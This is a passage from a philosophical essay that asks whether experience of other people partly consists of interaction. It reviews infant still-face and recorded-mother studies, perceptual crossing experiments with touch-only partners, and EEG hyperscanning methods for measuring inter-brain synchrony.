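That is a reasonable answer about cooperation. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, an explanation that mentioned only one of them would be incomplete. But an experience belongs to someone, and explaining how the pair moved the sofa doesn't settle whether one carrier's experience consists partly of what the other is doing.

### Being aware of someone else

The interaction claim is most plausible for mutual awareness. When two people watch a firework together, each is aware of the firework and that the other is watching it too. Psychologists call this joint attention, and it usually appears between about nine and eighteen months of age. Philosophers disagree about what makes it joint. If each person has to know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end, it is hard to believe that babies do it.

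The philosopher John Campbell avoids the series by treating joint attention as a basic relation. On his view, the other person is a constituent of the experience, much as the tomato is for a naive realist. Battich (2021), in *The Nature of Joint Attention*, rejects this and explains joint attention in terms of each person's own mental states. Two people watching a firework see it from different places, so their experiences cannot be exactly alike. Battich thinks each of them simply represents the situation as shared. People often assume by default that awareness is mutual, and they can be wrong.

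In *Enactive Intersubjectivity*, Thomas Fuchs and De Jaegher take a position closer to Campbell's. They think people understand one another through the interaction itself, as their gestures, voices and expressions influence each other from moment to moment. Froese and Fuchs go further and suggest that two interacting bodies can form an "extended body" through which both people encounter the world.

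But people can feel that awareness is mutual when it isn't. Someone who waves back at a stranger, and then realises that the stranger was waving to a friend behind them, felt for a moment that the two of them had noticed each other. Mutual awareness takes two people, but this example suggests that the feeling of it may need only one. An enactive theorist could make the testable reply that such mistakes are short-lived because the other person doesn't respond, and that a lasting feeling of contact needs a real partner.

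### Live and recorded mothers

The best-known tests used babies. The psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face procedure in 1978. In the standard version, a mother plays with her baby, then looks at the baby with a blank, unresponsive face, and then plays again, with each episode lasting two minutes. During the blank period, babies typically smile less, look away and become upset. Judi Mesman and colleagues reviewed more than 80 studies in 2009, confirmed the effect, and found that some of the distress lasts after the mother starts playing again. In 2008, Emese Nagy reported a similar response in 90 newborns aged 3 to 96 hours.

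The effect is well established, but a blank face is itself odd and perhaps frightening. De Jaegher and Di Paolo therefore rely more on an experiment that Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published in 1985. Babies about two months old and their mothers saw and heard each other over a live television link. The researchers then showed the babies a recording of their mothers from earlier in the session. The mothers were as lively and affectionate as before but were no longer responding to their babies, who became distracted and upset. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the babies had been sensitive to the interaction itself, not just to their mothers' expressions.

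Murray and Trevarthen showed the recording to only four babies, and always after the live period, so the babies may have become tired. In 1998, Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian repeated the experiment and found no sign that two-month-olds could tell the recording from the live link. In 1999, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues used a better design, switching from live to recorded and back to live without a break. The babies' behaviour changed during the recording and recovered afterwards, which tiredness would not explain. Kjell Morten Stormark and Hanne Cecilie Braarud found a similar effect in 2004 with babies of two to four months. Gallagher cites the 1999 and 2004 studies as replications but does not mention the failed replication of 1998.

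Babies in this age range can probably notice when their mother stops responding, though the evidence at two months is thin. They may not need a special sensitivity to people to notice this. In 1972, the psychologist John Watson reported that babies of about two months who could make a mobile turn by moving their heads began to smile and coo at it. A baby who enjoys having an effect on things might be upset by a recording of its mother for the same reason it would be upset by a mobile that stopped working.

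Even a perfect replication would not show that the interaction was part of the babies' experience. The recording and the live link provide different input, because only the live mother's smile depends on what the baby has just done, and the babies' brains could register that difference. The baby watching the recording is also awake and, as far as anyone can tell, unhappy, so losing its partner has not made it unconscious.

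### Tronick's expanded consciousness

Tronick has a more ambitious explanation of what babies lose. *A two-person neuroscience perspective on parent-infant dyadic expansion of consciousness* (Procissi, Capelli and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes his hypothesis. A baby and a caregiver each organise their own feelings, thoughts and bodily states into a state of consciousness. When they interact well, each takes in elements of the other's state, and together they form a "dyadic" state that is more complex and coherent than either could reach alone. In peekaboo, for example, the baby first responds to the mother, then learns the routine, and eventually starts the game because both of them know how it goes.

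In the 1980s, Tronick and Andrew Gianino estimated that even healthy mothers and babies are in matching states only about 30% of the time. These pairs kept falling out of step and getting back in step, and Tronick thinks babies learn to cope with stress from these repairs. If a baby rarely has such experiences, as in a bad orphanage, he expects its consciousness to become less complex and its emotions to flatten.

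Procissi and colleagues admit that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis, and they propose recording the mother's and baby's brains at the same time. Studies have measured babies' heart rhythms and stress hormones, which describe one person at a time. But the hypothesis first needs to be stated more clearly. Tronick's "state of consciousness" covers the organisation of the whole organism, including its physiology and behaviour, so a richer state need not be a richer experience. The phrase "dyadic state of consciousness" might also suggest a single experience that belongs to both mother and baby. The peekaboo example doesn't require this, because the mother and baby could each have their own experience, enriched by the other.

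The hypothesis cannot support the claim that people need others in order to be conscious at all, because it assumes that the baby and the caregiver each have a state of consciousness that interaction can expand.

### Growing up among people

The claim about development has the strongest evidence. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) that children become aware of themselves by learning to see themselves as others do. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued at about the same time that children's abilities appear first in interactions with other people and then within the child. A child talks with adults, then talks aloud to itself while playing, and finally thinks in silent speech.

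These are claims about self-consciousness and verbal thought. Mead expressly distinguished self-consciousness from having experiences such as pain. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) similarly argue in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that words, drawings and other shared symbols are a precondition for access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and report, but not for raw experience. They describe Joseph, a deaf boy who had grown up without any language and was eleven when the neurologist Oliver Sacks met him. Joseph could not grasp what a question was and seemed to live in the present, but he could draw and learned to play tic-tac-toe, so it is hard to doubt that he consciously saw the board.

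Helen Keller's case is harder to interpret. She lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and learned her first word at seven, when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. About twenty years later she called the years before it "that unconscious, yet conscious time of nothingness", but by then language had changed how she thought about her past. She had also lived with her family throughout and had invented signs to ask for things, so her case is evidence about lacking language rather than lacking other people.

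Severe neglect has measurable effects on children. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in Romanian institutions to foster families. At four and a half, the children assigned to stay in the institutions had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for those assigned to foster care and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. Institutions and families differed in more than the attention caregivers gave, but the random assignment shows that where the children lived affected their minds.

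None of this is a problem for the brain-based view. Overgaard and Michael point out that the psychologists whom enactive theorists criticise also think children learn to understand others by interacting with them.

### Newborns, octopuses and people in caves

One objection to the claim that nobody could be conscious at all without other people is that some creatures, such as newborn babies, seem to be conscious with little or no social life. In 2015, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues gently prodded the feet of ten babies less than a week old while scanning their brains. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in adults who felt the same kind of prod as painful, 18 also became active in the babies. This does not prove that the babies felt pain, but it is hard to believe that a crying newborn has no experience until somebody has interacted with it.

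Most octopus species live almost entirely alone. A female dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young grow up without parents, and adults seek out other octopuses mainly to mate. In 2021, Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber they had previously preferred if they had received a painful injection there. After such an injection, they also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. Researchers treat this pattern as a sign of pain in mammals. If octopuses feel pain, at least one kind of experience does not require a social life.

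Adults also remain conscious when they are cut off from others. In 1962, the French geologist Michel Siffre spent about two months alone in a cave. He came out on 14 September believing that it was 20 August, possibly because he had no daylight or clock. He could telephone his team on the surface, so he was not completely isolated, but he was still fully conscious between calls, when he felt cold and bored.

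In one enactive reply, Gallagher suggests that interaction begins before birth, which would make even newborns social beings. But a fetus nourished by its mother's blood is like the people keeping each other warm at the bus stop. By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, mother and fetus interact only if each adjusts how it affects the other. A mother who presses back when her baby kicks might come close to this kind of interaction, but nobody has shown that a baby would lack experience without it.

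Di Paolo and De Jaegher have a better reply about adults. They suggest that past interactions shaped the brain mechanisms people use to understand others, and that these mechanisms still depend on interaction when a person is alone. Siffre, for example, had grown up among people before he went into his cave. Heidegger similarly says that being alone is itself a way of being with others, because only someone who lives with others can miss them. But neither reply helps with the octopus, and by the 2010 definition a constituent has to be present at the same time as the thing it helps to constitute, so past interaction can only be an enabling condition.

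Enactive theorists can also say that they mean human consciousness, with its language, memories and sense of self, rather than bare experience. That is plausible, but it is a version of the claim about development.

The most consistent reply is to give up the claim that all consciousness is social, which participatory sense-making doesn't need. De Jaegher and Di Paolo define interaction as occurring between agents who already make sense of things for themselves, so interaction cannot be what first makes them such agents. Thompson and Cosmelli's argument that consciousness requires a living body would also apply to an octopus that had never met another octopus.

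Other people therefore strongly influence how consciousness develops and what it contains, but neither influence means that any of it is outside the head. The claim about awareness of another person is still open. Babies cannot say whether they feel that someone is there, and a recording differs from a live mother in ways that their brains could detect. A better test needs adults who can describe what they feel, and a setting simple enough that the interaction is almost the only difference between a real partner and a copy.

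## What happens when two people can sense each other only by touch?

By the mid-2000s, Charles Lenay and colleagues at the University of Technology of Compiègne in France had built the perceptual crossing experiment, in which two adults search for each other in a space that neither can see. Their only cue is a touch signal that is either on or off, and a computer records every movement and every touch. The idea came from the earlier experiments that linked mothers and babies by television. Each player can also meet a copy of the partner that moves at the same time as the real one but cannot respond, which replaces the television experiments' replay of a partner's earlier movements.

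### How the experiment works

Many later studies follow the version that Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami described in 2014 in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*. Two people sit at desks with a wall between them, wearing headphones that play a steady noise. Each has a trackball under one hand and a small motor in the other. Rolling the ball moves the player's "avatar", a marker 4 units wide, left or right along an invisible line 600 units long. The ends of the line join, so a player who keeps going in one direction returns to the start. The motor vibrates at a constant strength while the avatar overlaps an object.

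A player can run into three objects, all the same width:

- **The partner.** This is the other player's avatar. When the two avatars overlap, both players feel a vibration.
- **The shadow.** It stays 150 units from the partner's avatar and copies its movements exactly. Only the player who touches it feels anything.
- **The fixed object.** It never moves. Each player has one, which the other cannot feel.

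The vibration is the same for all three, so a player can tell them apart only by moving around. If the player passes over the fixed object and turns back, it is still there. The shadow may have gone, because the partner didn't feel the contact and had no reason to stop. The partner's avatar may have moved too, but the partner felt the contact and may also be turning back.

Players practise alone for three minutes, with a still object, a slow one and a faster one. Each trial then lasts a minute, and players click when they think they are touching their partner. Nobody tells them whether they were right, and neither player can sense the other's click. Because contacts are so brief, the researchers count a click as meant for the partner if the two avatars were within 70 units of each other one second earlier. If not, they check the shadow and then the fixed object.

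Estelle, Uhlig and colleagues (2024) provide downloadable plans for building the device in *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction*. In their version, players turn a handle around a circle, so the position of the hand matches the position of the avatar. The researchers expect an engineering student could build the set-up in a week.

### Finding each other without recognising each other

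In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) had pairs play three five-minute sessions and let them click as often as they liked. Players found each other, and most of their clicks were for the partner. But they also touched the partner far more often than the shadow, and they were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the shadow. They could tell moving objects from the fixed one, but apparently could not tell the partner from a copy.

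Players could do well anyway because when two searching people meet, both feel the vibration and turn back to check, so they keep crossing each other. A player who touches the shadow and turns back usually loses it. Someone who turned back after every contact and moved on from anything stationary would therefore spend most of the time with the partner, without ever working out which moving object was which. Computer models of simple agents, which nobody supposes can recognise anyone, behave in much the same way.

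Some enactive theorists took this as evidence that interaction can be part of social understanding, because the pair solved a problem that neither player had solved alone. In a 2012 comment, John Michael and Søren Overgaard objected that the players themselves had gained no insight. Mitchell Herschbach made a similar objection that year. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami later accepted much of this, noting that a player who clicked at regular or random moments would have scored about as well. The interaction brought the players together, but there was no evidence that it affected what either of them knew or felt.

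In *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012), Lenay and Stewart tried to answer the objection by giving each object its own sound, which played on contact. After two minutes, players could say which sound belonged to which object. But a player could do this just by noticing which moving object's sound came up most often, so the sounds, rather than the interaction, may explain the players' success.

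### Playing as a team

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami thought earlier players had failed to recognise each other because they had no reason to cooperate. They told 17 pairs of volunteers in Japan that each pair was a team in a tournament and that partners should help each other, but did not tell them how. A correct click earned the team a point and a wrong one lost it a point. Players could click only once in each of 15 trials.

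Team scores ranged from −1 to 27 out of a possible 30, and the median player got 92% of clicks right. The players clicked 386 times, and the researchers could match 382 of those clicks to an object:

| Object touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Shadow | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

The rates are low because a player touched the partner nearly 60 times in an average trial but could click only once. A contact with the partner was still nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the shadow, so players could tell them apart to some extent. The team credits the cooperative instructions, but the trials were also shorter than in the 2009 experiment, and the one-click limit and the points at stake were new. No group played the new version under the old instructions, so the experiment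 can't show which change mattered.

After each trial in which they had clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner at that moment, from 1 ("no experience") to 4 ("clear experience"). The researchers also measured turn-taking in the ten seconds before the click:

TT = 4 × C₁ × C₂ / T²

Here T is the number of time steps in those ten seconds, C₁ is the number in which the first player moved while the second was still, and C₂ is the reverse. TT is 1 if each player moves alone for exactly half the time, and 0 if one player does all the moving.

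| Outcome of the click | Average clarity | Average turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Both players clicked correctly | 3.11 | 0.23 |
| Only this player clicked correctly | 2.75 | 0.14 |
| This player clicked wrongly | 2.89 | 0.11 |

A pair would score 0.23 if each player moved alone for about 2.4 of the ten seconds, and 0.11 if each moved alone for about 1.7 seconds.

The argument that the interaction is constitutive starts with the middle row of this table. Players who clicked correctly while their partner did not reported experiences no clearer than those of players who clicked wrongly. If a player's sense of the partner depended only on what that player had detected, the correct clicks should have come with clearer experiences. Clarity was highest when both players succeeded, and those trials also had the most turn-taking. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami conclude that the experience depends on both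 people taking part and partly consists of their interaction. They started from Noë's view that perceiving is a skilled activity, and they treat perceiving another person as an activity that requires two people. They also say their results fit the theory that the mechanisms of consciousness are "embodied in our comportment within the (social) world".

They found further support in how often partners succeeded together. Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials and only one did in 76. But good players will often succeed in the same trial by chance. Given each player's own score, about 115 joint successes would be expected if partners had succeeded independently. The 16 or so extra joint successes suggest that partners' successes were linked, but not strongly.

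### Thirty-four people and 384 ratings

The 2014 statistics do not account for repeated ratings by the same people. The team pooled all 384 clarity ratings and compared the averages with one-tailed *t*-tests, which treat every rating as independent, but the ratings came from 34 people who each gave up to 15. Some people give high ratings more readily than others, and the best players contributed most of the joint successes. If the best players also tended to give high ratings, the averages would differ even if nobody's experience was clearer when both partners succeeded.

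One player clicked 11 times, always correctly, and the partner was also right in nine of those trials. Yet the player each time reported no experience of the partner, which accounted for 11 of the 19 lowest ratings in the experiment. The difference between joint successes and wrong clicks reaches the usual threshold for significance only if those 11 ratings are excluded (P = 0.017 without them, P = 0.072 with them). The difference between joint and single successes was clearer (P = 0.001), but that figure rests on the same assumption.

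This player is also a problem for the theory. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami suggest that the player may have taken part without emotional involvement. If so, a well-coordinated interaction is not enough for an experience of the other person, and something about the individual matters too.

### Replications

Two later studies used statistical models that do allow for repeated ratings, and both found the same pattern. Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, had ten pairs in Mexico City play 20 trials each. Players were right in 72% of their 311 clicks. Their clarity ratings divide as follows:

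| Outcome of the click | Ratings | Share rated "clear experience" |
|---|---|---|
| Both players clicked correctly | 157 | 44% |
| Only this player clicked correctly | 65 | 20% |
| This player clicked wrongly | 85 | 16% |

In the model, joint success was associated with clearer experience, while a player's own success had no detectable association with clarity after accounting for joint success. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 people, some of whom already knew about the experiment from the literature. But the finding no longer depends on treating each rating as coming from a different person.

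Hermans, Kasanova and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating real-time social interaction in pairs of adolescents*, tested 148 people aged 12 to 19 in Belgium. Players were told to imagine walking through a long, dark corridor that loops back on itself and trying to tell their partner apart from a "chair" and another moving thing. Most pairs played six rounds, without practice. After each round, players answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how far they had felt they were doing something together. Their answers averaged about 0.2 of a point higher when both players had clicked correctly than when one or neither had. Again, clicking correctly when their partner did not made no difference to players' answers.

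In *Capacity for social contingency detection continues to develop across adolescence*, Hermans and colleagues tested 205 Belgians aged 11 to 19 and found that the ability to detect a partner goes on developing through the teenage years. The adolescents did much worse at the task than the adults, with only 41.9% of their clicks correct. Players spent about 20 of every 60 seconds near their partners, so clicking at random moments would have been right about a third of the time, and the adolescents did only a little better than that. This is a fairer comparison than the one Hermans and colleagues made. They say the result was not at chance level, but they compared it with 50%, and it is below that. The adolescents improved with practice, from 25% correct in the first round to 50% in the sixth.

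Researchers have also used the task with autistic adults. According to Hermans and colleagues, a 2018 study found that autistic players clicked as accurately as others but moved differently during the game. Counting correct clicks can therefore miss differences in how people interact. The 2019 paper *Multi-Scale Coordination of Distinctive Movement Patterns During Embodied Interaction* examined how autistic and non-autistic partners coordinate their movements.

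It is less clear that the task measures anything about ordinary social life. *Ecological and convergent validity* compared 208 adolescents' performance on the task with reports of their day-to-day social contacts. The researchers had expected the task to be a better guide to those contacts than a questionnaire about social skills, but only the questionnaire was positively associated with them.

### Being touched, then touching

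It is hard to tell from turn-taking who is affecting whom. In *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, Kojima, Froese and colleagues (2017) went back to the 2014 recordings to find out. They were testing Merleau-Ponty's idea that people's most basic awareness of others comes from being touched. An apple that falls on someone's head doesn't feel like a touch from another person, but a branch that keeps stroking their arm in the wind might, until they move their arm and the branch doesn't respond.

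Kojima and colleagues used a statistic that measures how much one person's movements help to predict a vibration. In the second before a click that players rated 3 or 4, the vibrations they felt depended more on their partner's movements than on their own, so they were, in effect, being touched. After the clearest experiences this reversed, and the player who had clicked did more of the touching over the next five to ten seconds. After vaguer experiences, players tended to drift away.

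The result fits Merleau-Ponty's idea, but players often stop moving in order to click, which would also make them more passive just before a click. Kojima and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, though it would not explain why the partner's influence increased. Like the 2014 analysis, theirs pooled clicks from the same people. They included wrong clicks because they wanted to know what comes before a feeling of contact, whether or not the feeling is right.

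Players seem to learn to have this feeling. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness*, found that clarity ratings tended to rise over the 15 trials, although nobody told the players how they were doing. Early on, players often wrote that the other person seemed to be exploring them, and later they described taking turns or following a leader. The researchers found no compelling sign that the later trials were easier, which was possible because every team had the same starting positions in the same order. In Mexico City, clarity rose until about the fifth trial and then levelled off. There was no compelling evidence that accuracy had improved on average, so players' sense of their partner can become clearer without becoming more reliable.

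### What the players describe

The richest descriptions come from Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *Dancing together in virtual space*. They had 54 people in Mannheim, Germany, play 14 one-minute trials and write about what they had experienced and done in each of the last six. One player wrote that moving in unison with the partner felt "warm and safe". Another described leading and being led at the same time, like a "blind dance". Some players stopped noticing the equipment, and 18 of the 54 described the contact as if it were direct, comparing it to eye contact, a walk or a conversation.

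All 54 players wrote about finding their partner, and 52 wrote about not being sure that they had. The most frequent emotion was uncertainty or confusion. The words "I", "me" and "my" made up 10.2% of what they wrote, about twice the usual rate, while "we" and "our" made up 1.0%, compared with 0.7% in other kinds of text. Wagemann and colleagues say the figure for "we" is too close to normal to support conclusions about a shared state of mind.

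These reports are good evidence that a single on/off signal can give people a vivid sense of someone else. They are weaker evidence about what produces that sense, because the players knew a real person was in the next room and had been told to find that person. This also explains why they wrote far more about the partner than about the shadow, a difference that Wagemann and colleagues count as evidence that players could tell the two apart. The published analysis does not systematically compare the descriptions with the recorded movements, so it does not show how often someone who felt they were dancing had a partner who felt the same.

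People can also become aware through touch that they share an object. In *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, Loïc Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues asked 24 people to decide which objects their partner could feel too. They report that this awareness arose from how well the partners coordinated their movements. A shared object draws both partners to it, and each can leave and find it again, so they keep meeting there. Deschamps and colleagues see this as a first step towards an enactive account of joint attention. A player could also reason that a partner who keeps turning up in the same place has probably found something there. The experiment helps show how people come to know that they share an object, but it does not rule out that each of them works this out alone.

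### Input or ingredient?

The 2014 experiment answers one of the critics' objections, because its players did recognise their partners to some extent. The critics can still say that interaction only gives each player information, or, as Deschamps and colleagues summarise this view, that it is one more input to a judgement each person makes alone. For example, a player could keep still and wait for something that keeps coming back. Only the partner would do so reliably, because only the partner can feel the player. The player would then have identified the partner without cooperating, although the partner would probably mistake the motionless player for the fixed object.

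Deschamps and colleagues reply that if players judged separately, it would be a coincidence that they clicked so close together. In the 2014 experiment, when both players were right, the most common gap between their clicks was under two seconds, and short gaps were rarer when clicks from different trials were randomly paired. But partners in a trial feel the same vibrations at the same moments, so they could click close together even if they judged separately. Two football fans watching the same match on television in different cities will likewise shout at about the same time when someone scores.

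The better argument for the enactive side is that a player's clarity depends on the partner's success, even though the player can't sense the partner's click. That seems to require an explanation at the level of the pair. But the partner's success is also a sign of the kind of contact the two had. A long exchange with clear turns gives both players good evidence, so both are likely to click correctly and feel sure. A brief, confusing contact leaves both guessing, and one may guess right. The partner's click would then be evidence about the signals reaching the first player's hand, and those signals could explain the clarity. To test this, researchers would need to check whether joint success still predicts clarity among players who felt similar patterns of vibration. The model from Mexico City did not include those patterns.

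The experimenters also did not decide which trials would be reciprocal. They measured turn-taking after the fact, so a clear experience might cause turn-taking rather than result from it. Someone who becomes sure they have found their partner has a good reason to start signalling, and may not click until some seconds later. Skilled pairs may also be better at both turn-taking and clicking. A stronger experiment would assign reciprocity at random, for example by switching off one player's motor in some trials, so that this player could be touched but could not feel it or respond. If the other player's experience became vaguer, reciprocity would be a cause of clarity.

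Even that would not make it a constituent, because taking away the other person's responses also changes the input, as with the recordings of mothers. A partner whose motor is off would move differently, so the other player would feel different vibrations.

Wrong clicks come closest to separating the sense of a partner's presence from the partner's participation, because the player seemed to have that sense without the partner taking part. In Mexico City, players rated 48 of their 85 wrong clicks as "almost clear" or "clear" experiences of their partner. The rule for matching clicks to objects uses only one moment, so some of these players may have touched their partner a few seconds earlier. But if many had not, people can have a fairly clear sense of someone's presence without that person taking part at the time.

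Enactive theorists could reply, as they could about the wave, that such mistakes don't last. The 2014 experiment gives this some support. After the trial, players rated how confident they were that they had clicked correctly, and the lowest rating was more common after wrong clicks than after joint successes. Events later in the trial had apparently made some of them reconsider. This suggests that interaction helps people to correct a false sense of contact, which is different from the claim that a true sense of contact partly consists of interaction.

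Every player in these experiments was awake and conscious throughout, including the one who never felt the partner's presence but could still feel the motor buzzing. The experiments compare clearer and vaguer experiences of another person, so they cannot show that interaction is part of what makes someone conscious at all. They have established a link between reciprocity and how clearly players experience each other, and it has held up in three countries. They have not settled whether the interaction helps cause that experience or is part of it.

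### One experience or two?

Froese and colleagues distinguish two ways an experience could depend on two people. On the weaker view, the basis of perceiving someone extends across both people, but each still has their own experience. On the stronger view, the two can have joint awareness, meaning a single experience that each grasps from their own side.

Froese and colleagues tried to test the stronger view by timing. Varela had argued that the experienced present lasts one to three seconds. If two players shared one present moment, they should tend to click within three seconds of each other, and those clicks should go with clearer experiences. The first prediction did fairly well. In the model, the chance of a gap that short was 25% when both players were right and 14% otherwise. But after accounting for joint success, they found no clear evidence of a direct link between short gaps and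 clarity. They suggest that a larger sample might still reveal one.

Another result counts against the idea that the two players share a single experience. Once the model accounted for success, timing and learning, one player's clarity rating barely helped to predict the other's. Froese and colleagues take this to mean that their model had captured whatever the two players had in common. But if partners were having the same experience, we would expect their ratings to agree more closely than the outcome of the trial alone could explain.

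The players' written comments from 2014 also sometimes disagree. In the tenth trial of one well-coordinated pair, one player wrote, "It looks like we've established a way to communicate." In the same minute, the other had begun to wonder whether the thing was only an object. The two may have shared an experience in other trials, but clicks and ratings are crude ways to find out. Froese and colleagues think that a shared experience would require neural activity to become integrated across the two players, and they propose recording both brains during the game.

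## Do two people whose brains synchronise share an experience?

The method that Froese and colleagues proposed, recording two people's brains at the same time, is called hyperscanning. In 2002, Read Montague and colleagues linked two MRI scanners to record pairs of people playing a guessing game. Most later studies use electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or caps that track blood oxygen with near-infrared light, because people wearing them can sit together and move a little. For *Inter-Brain Synchronization during Social Interaction* (2010), Dumas, Nadel and colleagues recorded nine pairs who watched each other's hands on video and could choose whether to copy each other. The pairs' brain rhythms were more closely related when their hands moved in step. This kind of statistical relation is called inter-brain synchrony. Procissi and colleagues hope to look for it in mothers and babies to test Tronick's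 hypothesis.

Valencia and Froese (2020), in *What binds us?*, draw the boldest conclusion from such results. They argue that synchrony can integrate two brains, so that the physical basis of one person's experience includes activity in the other's brain. Two people who feel they are sharing a moment might then be having one experience, each from their own perspective.

### How researchers measure it

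An EEG signal contains rhythms of different speeds, such as the alpha rhythm at around 10 cycles a second. Researchers filter the signal to keep one range of speeds, then work out the rhythm's phase, which is how far it has got through its current cycle. They often compare two people's phases with the phase locking value:

PLV = (1/T) × |Σ e^(i(φ(t) − ψ(t)))|

φ(t) and ψ(t) are the two phases at moment t, and T is the number of moments. Each term in the sum is like an arrow of length 1 whose direction shows the gap between the phases at that moment. The value is 1 if the gap never changes, because all the arrows point the same way, and close to 0 if the gap keeps changing, because the arrows mostly cancel out.

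Two strangers in separate buildings could have alpha rhythms that run perfectly steadily at 10 and 10.2 cycles a second. The gap between the rhythms would change by a fifth of a cycle every second. Over five seconds it would go through a whole cycle, and the synchrony value would be 0. Over two seconds the value would be 0.76, and over one second 0.94, which looks like almost perfect synchrony. Real rhythms are less regular, but Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, found that analysing stretches of a second or less inflates the estimates. Many studies have used one-second stretches.

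*On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* (Burgess, 2013) uses pendulum clocks to explain how two brains can synchronise without affecting each other. In 1665, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two clocks on the same support ended up swinging in exactly opposite directions, because each nudged the other through the support. But two identical clocks too far apart to affect each other will also keep a steady gap between their swings for a while. Burgess paired EEG recordings of people who had never interacted and found links between them. More careful statistics would not have removed these links, because the recordings really were alike. He recommends a different measure, circular correlation, which measures whether one rhythm runs ahead of its usual course when the other does.

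Phase measures can also be misleadingly low. Avendano-Diaz, Sothmann and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain functional connectivity*, calculate that in about half of randomly chosen pairs, the two people's alpha rhythms differ by more than one cycle a second. When they simulated 30 pairs with realistic differences, the phase locking value came close to its benchmark in only two. A low value may therefore reflect a difference in the speed of two people's rhythms rather than how they interact.

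### Synchrony without a shared experience

Real synchrony can also arise without a shared experience. People who watch the same film on different days show similar patterns of brain activity because their brains respond to the same sights and sounds. Two people who clap in time also show similar activity, because their brains send similar commands to their hands. Paying closer attention can strengthen the synchrony in both cases.

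The fullest explanation of synchrony between people who interact is mutual prediction. In *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) describe how each person acts and predicts the other's actions, using overlapping brain systems for both. When one person reaches for a cup and the other sees it coming, similar activity occurs in both brains. This explains why interaction would produce more synchrony than watching a film together, but each person's predicting happens in their own brain.

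Researchers try to rule out some of these explanations by shuffling the pairs. They match each person's recording with one from a different pair and recalculate the synchrony. In *Meso-Py*, a study of mice, activity across the cortex had an average correlation of 0.19 between interacting animals, but 0.02 in shuffled pairs, so similarities common to every session could not explain the result.

Shuffling does not control for events peculiar to one session. Jones and colleagues imagine someone bursting into the laboratory and shouting in the third minute. Both participants' brains respond, which raises their synchrony. This increase disappears when the data are shuffled, so it could be mistaken for an effect of their interaction. The same is true of movements that two partners happened to make at the same time.

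Another control replaces the live partner with a recording, and much synchrony can remain. In 2010, Greg Stephens, Lauren Silbert and Uri Hasson scanned a woman telling a story, then scanned other people listening to the recording. Activity in many areas of the listeners' brains followed hers, usually a few seconds later, but this largely disappeared when they heard a story in a language they didn't understand. The woman could have been asleep while the others listened, so nobody would say that they were all having one experience.

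| Source of synchrony | Do shuffled pairs control for it? | Does a replayed partner control for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythms that happen to be alike | Yes | Yes |
| Pictures or sounds that come at the same times in every session | Yes | Yes, if the researchers replay them too |
| An interruption in one session | No | No |
| One person following the other's movements | No | Yes |
| Mutual prediction | No | Partly, because the recorded partner predicts nothing |

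If live partners synchronise more than a person and a recording do, the extra synchrony depends on influence in both directions. But each brain's input also differs between the live and recorded conditions, as it did with the recorded mothers.

### Recordings during perceptual crossing

The perceptual crossing game, in which players meet only through an on/off vibration, removes many of these problems because partners can't see or hear each other. A preprint that first appeared in 2025 as *Inter-brain Synchronization in the Alpha Band during Minimal Tactile Interaction* reported that players' alpha rhythms synchronised during the game, and that one pattern of synchrony, towards the front of the head, occurred when the players were further apart.

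The researchers have since revised the paper, now titled *Alpha-Band Inter-brain Connectivity during Minimal Tactile Interaction*, and call it exploratory. They compared real with shuffled pairs and identified a few candidate links between the two brains, the strongest in the alpha range, but none was statistically significant on its own. The relation between synchrony and the players' distance from each other no longer held once the analysis accounted for repeated measurements of the same pairs. In a public review from July 2026, *PREreview of Inter-brain Synchronization in the Alpha Band during Minimal Tactile Interaction*, Faber, Golmohamadian and colleagues found the work clear and compelling overall. They asked how the brain patterns differed from those of people at rest, whether the patterns also appeared in shuffled pairs, and whether the results would hold under a different threshold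 for counting a link.

Even the original result would have been odd evidence for a shared experience, because it linked a pattern of synchrony to moments when the players had little contact. The study also related brain activity to how the players moved, whereas testing Froese and colleagues' proposal would mean relating brain activity to how clearly the players felt each other's presence.

### Learning the same rules

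Some researchers now ask whether two brains carry the same information, rather than whether their rhythms synchronise. For *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) sat 24 pairs of people back to back in front of identical screens. Each pair first agreed how to sort 16 patterned shapes into four groups, for example by line thickness and contrast. They then sorted the shapes separately. Each shape appeared for a tenth of a second, and after every trial the pair saw whether both, one or neither of them had been right.

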